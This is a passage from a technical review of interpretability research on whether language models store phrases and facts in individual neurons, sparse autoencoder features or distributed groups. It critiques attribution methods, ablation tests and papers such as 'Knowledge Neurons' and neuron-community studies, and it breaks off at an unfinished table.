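Here x is a vector of activations from the language model, such as the activations of all the neurons in one layer. The first step, the encoder, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations f, in which nearly every entry is zero. The second, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up columns of W_dec, one for each active feature. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, give the quantity that training minimises as

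‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs fix the number of active features directly. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), autoencoders for the Qwen and Llama models keep only the k strongest features, while those for Gemma 3 discard any feature below a learned threshold.

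The penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many neurons each one involves. If the same 400 neurons always fire together on "once upon a", the description with the lowest penalty is a single feature whose decoder column has an entry for each neuron. If those neurons contribute equally to the lead of "time", as in case B, switching off the feature would remove the whole lead, while removing ten of the neurons would hardly change it. The phrase would have one feature but still be distributed over 400 neurons. To distinguish this from storage in one neuron, a researcher has to count the sizeable entries in the feature's decoder column.

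Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Many of the learned features were near copies of single neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, these near copies made up almost none of the activity in early layers but over half from the middle of the model onwards.

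Phrases were an exception. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and, for each, picked the neuron and the learned feature that best detected it. The neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, meaning that a random example with the phrase outscored a random one without it 98.8% of the time. But if a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and the rest of the text resembles the negative examples, about 1,200 other tokens will outscore a typical occurrence. The text that most strongly activated each unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the learned features and close to 0% of the neurons. The figure was 20.1% for neurons in a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons because it sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward blocks.

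This is the best recent evidence that single neurons rarely specialise in a phrase, but it is weaker evidence that the model stores phrases in the learned features. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, around 7,600 of the 8,100 that matched a neuron reappeared when the researchers trained it again from a different random start. Only about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000 or so did. Features for phrases presumably belong mostly to the group that didn't match a neuron, so another training run might well divide the phrases differently.

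### The "Once upon a time" feature

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues learned features, lists a GPT-2 Small feature labelled "instances of the phrase 'Once upon a time.'" It is number 2150 of 24,576 in an autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream between the model's first two layers (numbered 0 and 1 on the site). GPT-4o mini wrote the label, and an earlier label by GPT-3.5 Turbo was "phrases indicating a sequence of events starting with 'Once'".

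The second description may be more accurate. The token that the feature promotes most is " Upon", a plausible continuation of "Once", and "time" isn't among the top ten. A feature that fires on "Once" can't be responding to the whole phrase, because the model hasn't processed the rest of it yet. The feature is also active on 0.013% of tokens, or 130 per million, which seems far too often for "Once upon a time" in ordinary web text.

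This evidence is inconclusive. " Upon" scores 0.89, barely ahead of the fragment "xus" at 0.87, and reading a feature from such an early layer through the output matrix has the same weakness as the logit lens. The feature's activations would settle what it responds to, but Neuronpedia lists none. Running the autoencoder on "Once we arrived", "Once upon a time" and "twice upon a time" would show at which tokens the feature activates.

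Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give another reason for doubt. They studied the same collection of autoencoders, mostly at a later layer, and estimated that 35 to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. Short, frequent sequences dominate the training text, so an autoencoder can reduce its error substantially by giving them features of their own. Such a feature reflects how often a sequence occurs and need not correspond to anything the model uses. To address this, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the autoencoder a separate lookup table with a standard vector for each token, leaving the features to account for the rest. Fewer than 5% of the features in the new autoencoders responded to any single token on its own.

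Even if the label were right, the feature would reveal little about feed-forward neurons. Its column is a direction in the residual stream, with no entries for individual neurons, and the eleven layers that follow have not yet run at that point.

### Features and neurons compared on facts

Chen and colleagues tested whether learned features matter more to a model's answers than neurons do. They used facts such as "The capital of Flanders is Brussels" in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They zeroed the features or neurons most relevant to each fact and measured the fractional fall in the probability of the right answer. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini describe each feature or neuron from the three examples that activated it most strongly, then predict its activation on six new ones. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual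 activations.

| Units | Fall in probability, 2B | Fall in probability, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the feed-forward layer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Features of neuron activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

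The top row is not a like-for-like comparison, because the residual stream also contains what attention and all earlier layers have added. The third row is a fairer comparison, and features still have a much larger effect per unit than neurons. But removing one feature can change the activations of hundreds of neurons, so we would expect this difference if facts were distributed over neurons.

Part of the gap may also come from how neurons and features were removed. Zeroing a neuron leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. To zero a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, minus that feature. They compared the result with the untouched model, so the measured effect includes reconstruction error. A better baseline would have been the model running on the reconstruction with no feature removed.

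The features were also more specific than the neurons. When the researchers varied the share of facts about five chosen relations in the input, the corresponding features became more active as the share rose, while the neurons' activations were well above zero even when the input contained no such facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models on invented private details and then erased them by setting feed-forward weights to zero. Afterwards, the models answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly when the weights had been chosen using features, compared with about 20% when they had been chosen using neurons.

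### Why a response is not a cause

A neuron may respond only to "once upon a" without helping to predict "time". Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of OPT's token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them, apparently to remove the current word from the residual stream before the model predicts the next. A detector for "once upon a" could similarly be lowering the score of "a".

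The strength of a neuron's response isn't a reliable guide to its effect on the model's predictions either. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost exclusively on French text. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Searching by activation can also miss neurons that contribute to the prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a late-layer neuron that fires before forms of the verb "be", whatever the language. A similar neuron for "time" would be active after "for the first" and "at the same" as well as after "once upon a". It would fail any test of selectivity for "once upon a", yet it could supply much of the lead that "time" has over other tokens. To find it, a researcher would have to rank neurons by their effect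 on the logit of "time".

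## Ranking neurons by their influence on the answer

An attribution method scores each neuron by its effect on the probability or logit of a chosen word. One such score is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit, aᵢ (vᵢ · u_target), but this misses effects that pass through later layers. Zeroing each neuron in turn would capture those effects too, but would take 36,864 runs of GPT-2 Small for each prompt. Much of the research on facts therefore uses gradients, following Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, called the highest-scoring neurons "knowledge neurons".

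### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the target's probability changes when an activation changes slightly, which can be misleading when the model already gives one word a probability near 1. In case A, one neuron supplies the entire 4-logit lead of "time" over "midnight". If these are the only two candidates, "time" has a probability of 0.98, and slightly reducing the neuron's activation hardly lowers it. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a score of only 0.07, although zeroing the neuron would lower the probability of "time" to 0.50.

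Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this problem by adding up the gradient along the whole path from zero to the observed activation. Dai and colleagues define a neuron's score as

Attr(wᵢ) = w̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄ᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

where w̄ᵢ is the neuron's activation on the prompt and P(αw̄ᵢ) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is held at a fraction α of that value. They approximate the integral with 20 steps. If only one neuron moves, the integral of the rate of change is simply the total change, P(w̄ᵢ) − P(0). The neuron in case A scores 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48, exactly what zeroing it would cost.

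The method saves time only if many neurons are scaled together, because a single backward pass then gives all their gradients. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling one neuron at a time would have taken 36,864 × 20 × 9, or 6.6 million, gradient computations, so they presumably scaled whole layers at once. A neuron's score is then its share of the layer's joint effect, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing that neuron alone. In case C, where ten neurons supply 4 logits each, zeroing one leaves "time" 36 logits ahead and its probability unchanged. If the ten are in the same layer and are scaled together, the fall in probability from 1.00 to 0.50 is divided among them, and each scores 0.05.

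To score neurons on "once upon a", a researcher first records the activation of every feed-forward neuron at "a". They then set the activations in one layer to a twentieth of their recorded values, let the later layers recompute, and take the gradient of the probability of "time" with respect to each neuron's activation in that layer. They repeat this at two twentieths, three twentieths and so on up to the full values, then multiply each neuron's average gradient by its recorded activation. After doing the same for the other layers, they keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. Neurons that respond earlier, at "upon", get no score because Dai and colleagues examined only the position where the model predicts the answer.

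The number of neurons that pass this threshold is informative. In case A, one neuron passes. In case B, if the 400 neurons are in one layer, each scores about 0.0012 and all 400 pass, because none scores higher than the rest.

### The paraphrase filter, and a substitute for phrases

Some of the neurons above the threshold may express grammar or common words instead of the fact. To remove them, Dai and colleagues ran the procedure on an average of 8.63 wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that passed the threshold in more than a certain percentage of the wordings. They started at 70% and adjusted this percentage in steps of five points until the facts in each relation had an average of two to five neurons.

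The famous result of about four neurons per fact is therefore largely a product of this tuning, and is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs. The count changes with the cut-off. For example, *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) applied the same kind of attribution to how models spell words letter by letter, and kept the top 1% of neurons for each token.

A fixed phrase such as "Once upon a" can't be paraphrased, because rewording it produces a different phrase. One alternative to paraphrasing is to place the phrase after various unrelated texts and keep only the neurons that score highly every time. This excludes neurons that respond to children's stories in general, but not neurons that respond to "upon a", because every prompt contains those words.

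A contrasting prompt can filter out neurons that are active with or without the phrase. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* scales each activation from its value on a paired sentence instead of from zero. If "sat upon a" is the pair for "once upon a", a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero, and the remaining scores reflect what "once" adds. Neurons that promote "time" after many prompts, such as "for the first", are harder to handle because the phrase may depend on them. It's better to label them as shared than to discard them.

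### The original results

Dai and colleagues studied BERT base using 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as a country's capital. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For comparison, they also selected neurons by activation alone and applied the same filters. They then set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them.

| | Selected by integrated gradients | Selected by activation |
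|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

It's striking that about four neurons out of 36,864 can change an answer's probability this much. But the percentages are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the answer might well remain the model's first choice. That is weaker than the necessity in case A. The comparison also favors integrated gradients, which selects neurons for the expected effect of zeroing them, while ranking by activation does not.

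The overlap between facts is better evidence that the neurons are specific to individual facts. Facts with different relations had almost no neurons in common, but two facts with the same relation shared more than a quarter of theirs. Those shared neurons may express the relation "is the capital of" rather than the answer "Dublin". On sentences from the web, the selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when a sentence contained both the subject and the (masked) answer, and 0.019 when it was chosen for the subject alone. The neurons therefore weren't responding only to the templates used to find them.

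### Influence without storage

A neuron can change the probability of "time" without containing any information about the phrase. Suppose "time" has a logit of 4 and the only significant alternative, "the", has a logit of 1. A neuron that promotes function words then adds 2 to the logit of "the". The probability of "time" falls from 0.95 to 0.73, so the neuron scores −0.22. It would get the same score for other targets with similar logits, such as "milk" after "crying over spilt" or "Paris" after "the capital of France is".

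This neuron would rank near the top for every phrase and fact if neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their scores. The original method's threshold admits only positive scores, so it would exclude this neuron. But it would admit a neuron with the opposite effect, which subtracts 2 from "the" and scores +0.22 for every target. Both neurons influence the completion, but neither stores it. A neuron that stores part of "once upon a time" should matter more for "time" after "once upon a" than for other words after other prompts.

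Some neurons do have such general effects. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "token frequency neurons", which shift the whole output towards or away from overall word frequencies. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found the same few neurons among the top scorers for nearly every fact in GPT-2 Small's last layer. Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer's lead over another token, instead of on its probability, partly solves this problem. The probability of "time" depends on the logits of all tokens, but its lead over "midnight" depends only on the logits of those two, so a neuron that changes only the logit of "the" scores zero.

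### Filtering out the neurons that recur

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) built a correction for such neurons into the ranking. They studied Llama-2-7B and, as a check, Mistral-7B. In these models' gated layers, they scaled the linear factor of each activation, which gave better results than scaling the gate. Because the answers could be long, they made each question multiple-choice and scored neurons by their influence on the option letter, combining the scores from three prompt templates.

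They then multiplied each neuron's score by

log(|C| / (n + 1))

where |C| is the number of questions and n is the number of questions for which the neuron passed the threshold. Applied to 100 fixed phrases, this would multiply the score of a neuron found for one phrase by log 50, or about 3.9, and reduce the score of a neuron found for 99 of them to zero. From the 20 highest scorers for each question, they finally removed any neuron found for more than 30% of the questions. Among these common neurons were some that promoted "in" and "and", the names of months, or the option letters themselves. Between 12 and 17 neurons per question remained, a count that again depends on the cut-off, here 20.

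The researchers doubled or zeroed the remaining neurons and divided the average change in the answer's probability by the change for unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affected unrelated questions just as much. One set of 552 questions covered six school subjects, and another of 600 asked for facts in six languages.

| How neurons were selected | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
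|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| New method, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| New method, common neurons removed | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

On the school subjects, the neurons found by the adapted original method affected their own questions no more than unrelated ones. Removing the common neurons made a large difference, particularly for languages. The highest ratios probably overstate how specific the neurons are to single facts, because a neuron that handles Arabic in general would affect Arabic questions but not French ones. Multiple choice is unnecessary for "once upon a time", since "time" is a single token, and choosing option C is a different task from completing a phrase.

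### One fact, several wordings

Dai and colleagues' filter assumes that different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They found the neurons for each wording separately, then calculated

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / all neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings yield five neurons each, and these fifteen results include twelve different neurons. If two of the twelve appear more than once, the consistency is 2/12, or 0.17.

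Using the original attribution method and a fixed threshold, they classed 44% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA2-7b and 84% in LLaMA3-8b. Three attribution methods agreed on 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on the threshold, so the scores are more informative. They averaged about 0.03 for inconsistent facts and only 0.16 to 0.25 even for those classed as consistent, so hardly any fact seems to have one fixed set of neurons.

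Low consistency could also mean that the attribution is unstable. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. In one example, replacing "has the position of" with "holds the position of" changed which neurons were found. But some evidence suggests that the differences are real. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons found for one wording affected the answer to that wording considerably more than changing the neurons found for other wordings.

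Erasing the neurons supports the same conclusion. When the researchers zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Some of that damage may come from the number of neurons removed, which could be tested by zeroing a random set of equal size.

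The researchers conclude that neurons are specific to a query and that attention selects the ones that produce the answer. If so, facts are more like fixed phrases than they seem, because "The capital of China is" and "China's capital is" would be separate word sequences, each with its own neurons for "Beijing". A phrase with only one wording avoids this complication, although its neurons could still change with the text before it.

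### Several sets for one wording

A single wording may also be stored in more than one set of neurons, as in case C. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, the same group (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for "degenerate knowledge neurons", separate sets that can each express the same fact. They call the sets degenerate rather than redundant because each also helps to express other facts.

They started from the knowledge neurons for a fact and treated two neurons as close if a large weight connects them, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They gradually raised the distance at which neurons count as one cluster, kept the clusters that stayed the same over a wide range of distances, and discarded those that gave the answer too low a probability. This produced between two and eight sets per fact in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. They then suppressed the sets one after another. While at least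 one set remained, the answer's probability fell by less than 20%. Suppressing the last one brought the total drop to about 40 to 60%.

As in case C, removing only one of these sets would have made the fact look distributed. The match with case C is incomplete, because an answer that started at 0.80 would still have a probability of 0.32 to 0.48 with every set suppressed. Other parts of the model must therefore support it too. The rest of the model also kept running, so the experiment shows that one set can substitute for the others, but not that it could produce the answer alone.

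### From a ranking to a removal test

A ranking can show that a neuron influences a given target after a given prompt, but not that a group of neurons is necessary, because individual effects don't add up when neurons are redundant or later layers compensate. In *ACE* (2025), Qwen3-8B still answered 59.4% of questions correctly with 27 neurons removed that had high importance scores but whose output vectors didn't favour the right token. Removing 27 neurons that did favour it lowered accuracy much more.

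Neurons that don't favour the target can also matter. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, distinguish "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. For "once upon a time", a query neuron might respond to the phrase and activate a value neuron that promotes "time" in many contexts. The association would then lie in the connection between the two neurons.

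The quality of the ranking also affects how distributed a behaviour appears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared integrated gradients with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs one backward pass instead of ten. The task was to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in Llama 3.1 8B. One test kept the top-ranked neurons and set all others to their average activations, and a second test set the top-ranked neurons to their averages and kept the rest. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, while integrated gradients needed more. The number of neurons found by a ranking is therefore only an upper limit on how many the model needs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP only to select candidates, 32 at each of three positions, and then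 intervenes on the model to test whether they are sufficient.

Removal tests can check rankings that don't use gradients. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, searched the weights of several models for the neurons whose key vectors were closest to the vector for "CEO". After they removed the closest 2% in OPT-6.7B, the model's accuracy at naming companies' chief executives was 7.2%, compared with 86.6% after random removals of the same size. Its accuracy on national capitals after the same removal of "CEO" neurons was 100%. The removed neurons were thus necessary for the task and fairly specific to it, but they numbered roughly 10,000 and served a whole topic instead of one association.

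## Small groups of neurons that pass the removal test

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found groups far smaller than the set of "CEO" neurons. Many of the groups have fewer than ten neurons, and some promote common phrases. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 feed-forward neurons in 32 layers. Their study is the strongest evidence that a model can depend on a few neurons for a phrase, although a model could complete the phrase they report in most detail without having memorized it.

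### Finding neurons that act together

Most searches start with a behaviour and look for the neurons behind it. Shilov and colleagues started with ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and looked for neurons that kept turning up together. For each prompt, they took the model's top prediction and scored every neuron at the last position by

|aᵢ · ∂ log P(top word) / ∂aᵢ|

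which is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the word's log probability. Near-certainty makes such scores too small, as in case A, but in a choice between two words it shrinks them all by the same factor, and the researchers needed only the ranking. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

They then linked pairs of neurons that reached the top five on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used the Leiden clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups with strong internal links. The researchers repeated the division at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked highly on more than 20% of prompts.

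### Removing a community, or keeping only the community

Every prompt yields five top neurons per layer, even if thousands contribute equally, so a community isn't evidence of localised storage until it passes a causal test. Shilov and colleagues ran three tests on another ten million prompts, each at the last position and within a chosen set of the community's layers.

| Neurons set to zero in those layers | Change required (KL) | What a pass means |
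|---|---|---|
| The community | at least 0.7 | The community is necessary |
| All except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 | The community is sufficient within those layers |
| All except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 | The layers matter for this prompt |

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two sets of next-word probabilities and is zero when they are identical. If the model was almost certain of a word, a KL of 0.7 means the word's probability has fallen to about 0.5, and a KL of 0.2 means it is still about 0.82. A community can therefore count as necessary even if the word remains the model's first choice. The third test rules out cases where the layers do nothing for a prompt, since keeping any set of neurons would then preserve the prediction.

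The sufficiency test is weaker than its name suggests because it removes only the other neurons in the community's own layers. Attention and all the other feed-forward layers run as usual. For a community in five layers, that leaves 27 feed-forward layers in which thousands of neurons may also contribute.

### "Each other"

One community, made up of six neurons in five layers between layers 12 and 29, promotes the phrase "each other". After "farmers often come together to help", the intact model gives "each" a probability of 0.81. With the six neurons set to zero, the top prediction becomes "their", at 0.67. That leaves at most 0.33 for "each", so its lead over "their" fell by at least 2.1 logits, from 1.4 or more to −0.7 or less. Shilov and colleagues also say that the community promotes "each" only as part of this phrase, which suggests that it is specific, but they give no figure for this.

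That is a large effect for six neurons, but the prompt contains no part of the phrase. The neurons help the model begin "each other" instead of something like "their neighbours". The test doesn't cover the step from "each" to "other", which comes a word later and is the one comparable to completing "once upon a" with "time". The prompt also fails the single-target criterion, since "their" and "them" would both make sense. The example shows that a preference for a set expression can depend on six neurons, but not that six neurons store its ending.

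In the study's best-controlled example, six neurons in six layers promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested them on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the community had passed its tests on those prompts. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Keeping only the six neurons plus four that are always on, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

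Removing the six neurons hardly changed some predictions, including those for common expressions such as "to give you an example". A plausible explanation is that the model has learned the expression separately and doesn't need the general rule to finish it.

The "an" community also shows how single-neuron tests can miss a small group. The researchers reduced its layers to the six neurons and the always-on ones, then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts. Keeping only the strongest of the six, in layer 14, gave a KL of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were missing. Yet removing that neuron, or any other single one, from the full six left the KL between 0.06 and 0.07. This is case C on a small scale. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one of seven neurons raised the KL from 0.05 to 7.37.

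### How many communities serve phrases

At one of the six settings, 5,281 communities passed the tests on at least ten prompts each. Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, label each community using up to 100 prompts and the predictions before and after removal. The largest class was "common phrases", with 42.3% of the communities, or about 2,230.

Not all of these are fixed phrases, because the class combines four labels. One covers expressions whose wording never changes, and the labelling instructions give "from time to time" and "on behalf of" as examples. The other three cover a word promoted after several related triggers (such as "along" after "come" or "happen"), a choice between continuations of one word ("demand for" or "demand to"), and a choice between near-synonyms. The researchers don't give a separate count for fixed phrases or ablation results by class,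 and they warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. The number of fixed-phrase communities at this setting is therefore at most about 2,230 and could be much lower.

A community explained a layer's contribution if it passed all three tests. Communities from all six settings explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of the test prompts, and those of at most 16 neurons did so on 6.7%. A single community explained at least twelve layers on 3.3% of prompts. At the setting used for labelling, communities explained 5.7% of prompts. Common phrases accounted for 31.3% of the prompts with a labelled community, and therefore for at most 1.8% of all prompts.

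Some of this coverage would occur by chance. In a smaller comparison, communities covered 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% when their members were shuffled within each layer. The shuffled groups contain the same influential neurons, so some of their successes may come from a single neuron acting alone. The same comparison included communities built from neurons ranked by activation times output-vector length, the measure Haviv and colleagues used to choose neurons in their idiom experiment. These covered 2.7% of prompts, no better than the shuffled groups.

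Coverage was almost identical on the discovery prompts and the test prompts, so the results don't depend on reusing the discovery prompts. But a community's own list of prompts includes, by definition, only those on which it passed the removal test. Measuring how often a behaviour depends on its community requires an independent sample, like the 8,000 prompts ending in "an", and the study reports no such sample for a phrase. Zeroing neurons instead of setting them to their average activation is a smaller concern here, because average activations in Llama are close to zero.

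The other 90% of text isn't evidence of distributed storage either, as the researchers point out. The method links two neurons only if they share at least five prompts in the ten million, so it could easily miss the neurons for a rare idiom. It doesn't examine earlier positions, where a neuron might respond to "once upon" before the model reaches "a". It also excludes the last two layers, where influence seemed less concentrated in a few neurons. Finally, unlike the discovery data, the test data included no memorised passages from famous books.

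The clustering also handles shared neurons poorly, because at each setting a neuron can belong to only one community. A neuron that promotes "time" after "once upon a", "for the first" and "at the same" should belong to three. The clustering must either merge the phrases or assign the neuron to one of them, leaving the other two groups incomplete. Using six settings helps, but each setting still has this restriction.

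### One neuron for one person or place

A fixed phrase appears in one form, whereas a person or place comes up in many different sentences. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one entity whatever the sentence is about. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" through Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of the name, they converted each neuron's activation into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above its average on generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

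(mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The top neuron became the candidate "entity cell". For 99% of entities, it was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

The formula gives high scores to neurons that are strongly and consistently active, but the researchers used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z-scores of 10 and 12 gets a score of 121, while one with z-scores of 3.00 and 3.02 gets about 900 because its two values happen to be close. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the results unstable, so the candidates need causal evidence.

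The test used "negative ablation", which multiplies a neuron's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, ablating a candidate neuron this way caused a substantial loss for its own entity without destabilising the model in 131 cases.

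Negative ablation is harsher than removal. Suppose a neuron supplies 1 logit of an answer's 4-logit lead. Setting the neuron to zero leaves a lead of 3, so the model still gives the same answer. Multiplying it by −3 changes its contribution from 1 to −3 and reduces the lead to 0. A neuron can therefore pass this test even if the model would easily give the same answer without it.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to restore knowledge of an entity whose name was missing. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average internal state of an entity, and activated one or a few neurons. The 109 questions were about the 131 entities, and the model could answer every question when it saw the real name. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions when the researchers activated the matching entity's neurons, and for 1.8% when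 they activated another entity's. Activating one neuron worked almost as well as activating five.

These controls make it hard to attribute the result to chance, but the success rate is probably inflated. The researchers tried nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual distance from its average, and reported the best result. They say a fixed strength would be a fairer test.

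The effect was much weaker outside the Qwen family.

| Model | Entities that passed negative ablation (of 200) | Of those, entities that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, ablating the target's neuron also reduced recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, also had candidates in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the method failed for Mark Twain, China and Berlin. The model may represent them with several neurons, or the ranking may have picked the wrong one.

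It is also uncertain how specific each neuron is to its entity. The same neuron ranked first for Paris in several scripts, so it can't be responding to just one spelling. But Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured the activations at that word, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than to the city, club or person.

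### Other circuits counted in neurons

Evidence from whole tasks also suggests that a small group of neurons can be enough. The roughly 200 neurons that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports for verb agreement were found using 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 others. The paper also reports that circuits made of neurons, measured by their activations, could be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Circuits made of coordinates of the layer's output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made of neurons, so some processing may have seemed distributed in earlier work because researchers counted the wrong units.

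An attribution method may find one group of neurons that passes the removal test and miss others, because there are so many candidates. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods to select the top 10% of neurons for each example, or 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. They then compared the neurons that recurred across a task's examples. On average, only 16% of the recurring neurons found by either method were found by both.

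Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a model to be sparse. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only 8 can be active at any token. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", keeping 11 neurons and setting all the others to zero was enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. Removing those 11 reduced it to 20% of its usual probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, they found a sufficient group of at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. They chose and tested each group on the same prompt, so these results give little indication of whether a group would work on other prompts.

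They also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. The same computation can therefore be localised in one layer and distributed in another, so a phrase stored in a few neurons in one model may not be stored that way in others.

### Triggering recall and holding the target

A neuron can be necessary for an answer because it starts the recall, even if the answer is stored elsewhere. Entity cells are probably an example. If the Obama neuron helps the model answer both "Michelle" and "Hawaii", its fixed output vector can't distinguish the two answers. Other parts of the model must combine the entity with the question and supply the right word. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as giving access to distributed factual circuits.

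Neurons that respond to the input can be many layers away from those that promote the answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It found 257 influential neurons, 23 of which the researchers singled out for their especially clear descriptions. Those associated with Dallas and nearby places were in layers 0 and 5, those that promote capitals in layers 17 to 23, and those that promote "Austin" in layers 30 and 31. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for Texas, the model still named state capitals, but not Texas's. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, this example doesn't show that such a separation is typical.

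Yu and Ananiadou found that many neurons in the shallow and middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama only activate other components. These neurons greatly outnumber those that also contribute directly to the prediction, but they become less common from about 60% of the way through the model.

A fixed phrase could work in the same way, with a few neurons in an early layer triggering many later neurons that together complete the phrase. Suppose that one neuron in layer 2 responds to "once upon a", and that 400 neurons in layers 8 to 11 respond to its output. If each of the 400 adds 0.01 to the lead of "time", they add 4 in total.

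| Experiment | Change in the lead of "time" |
|---|---|
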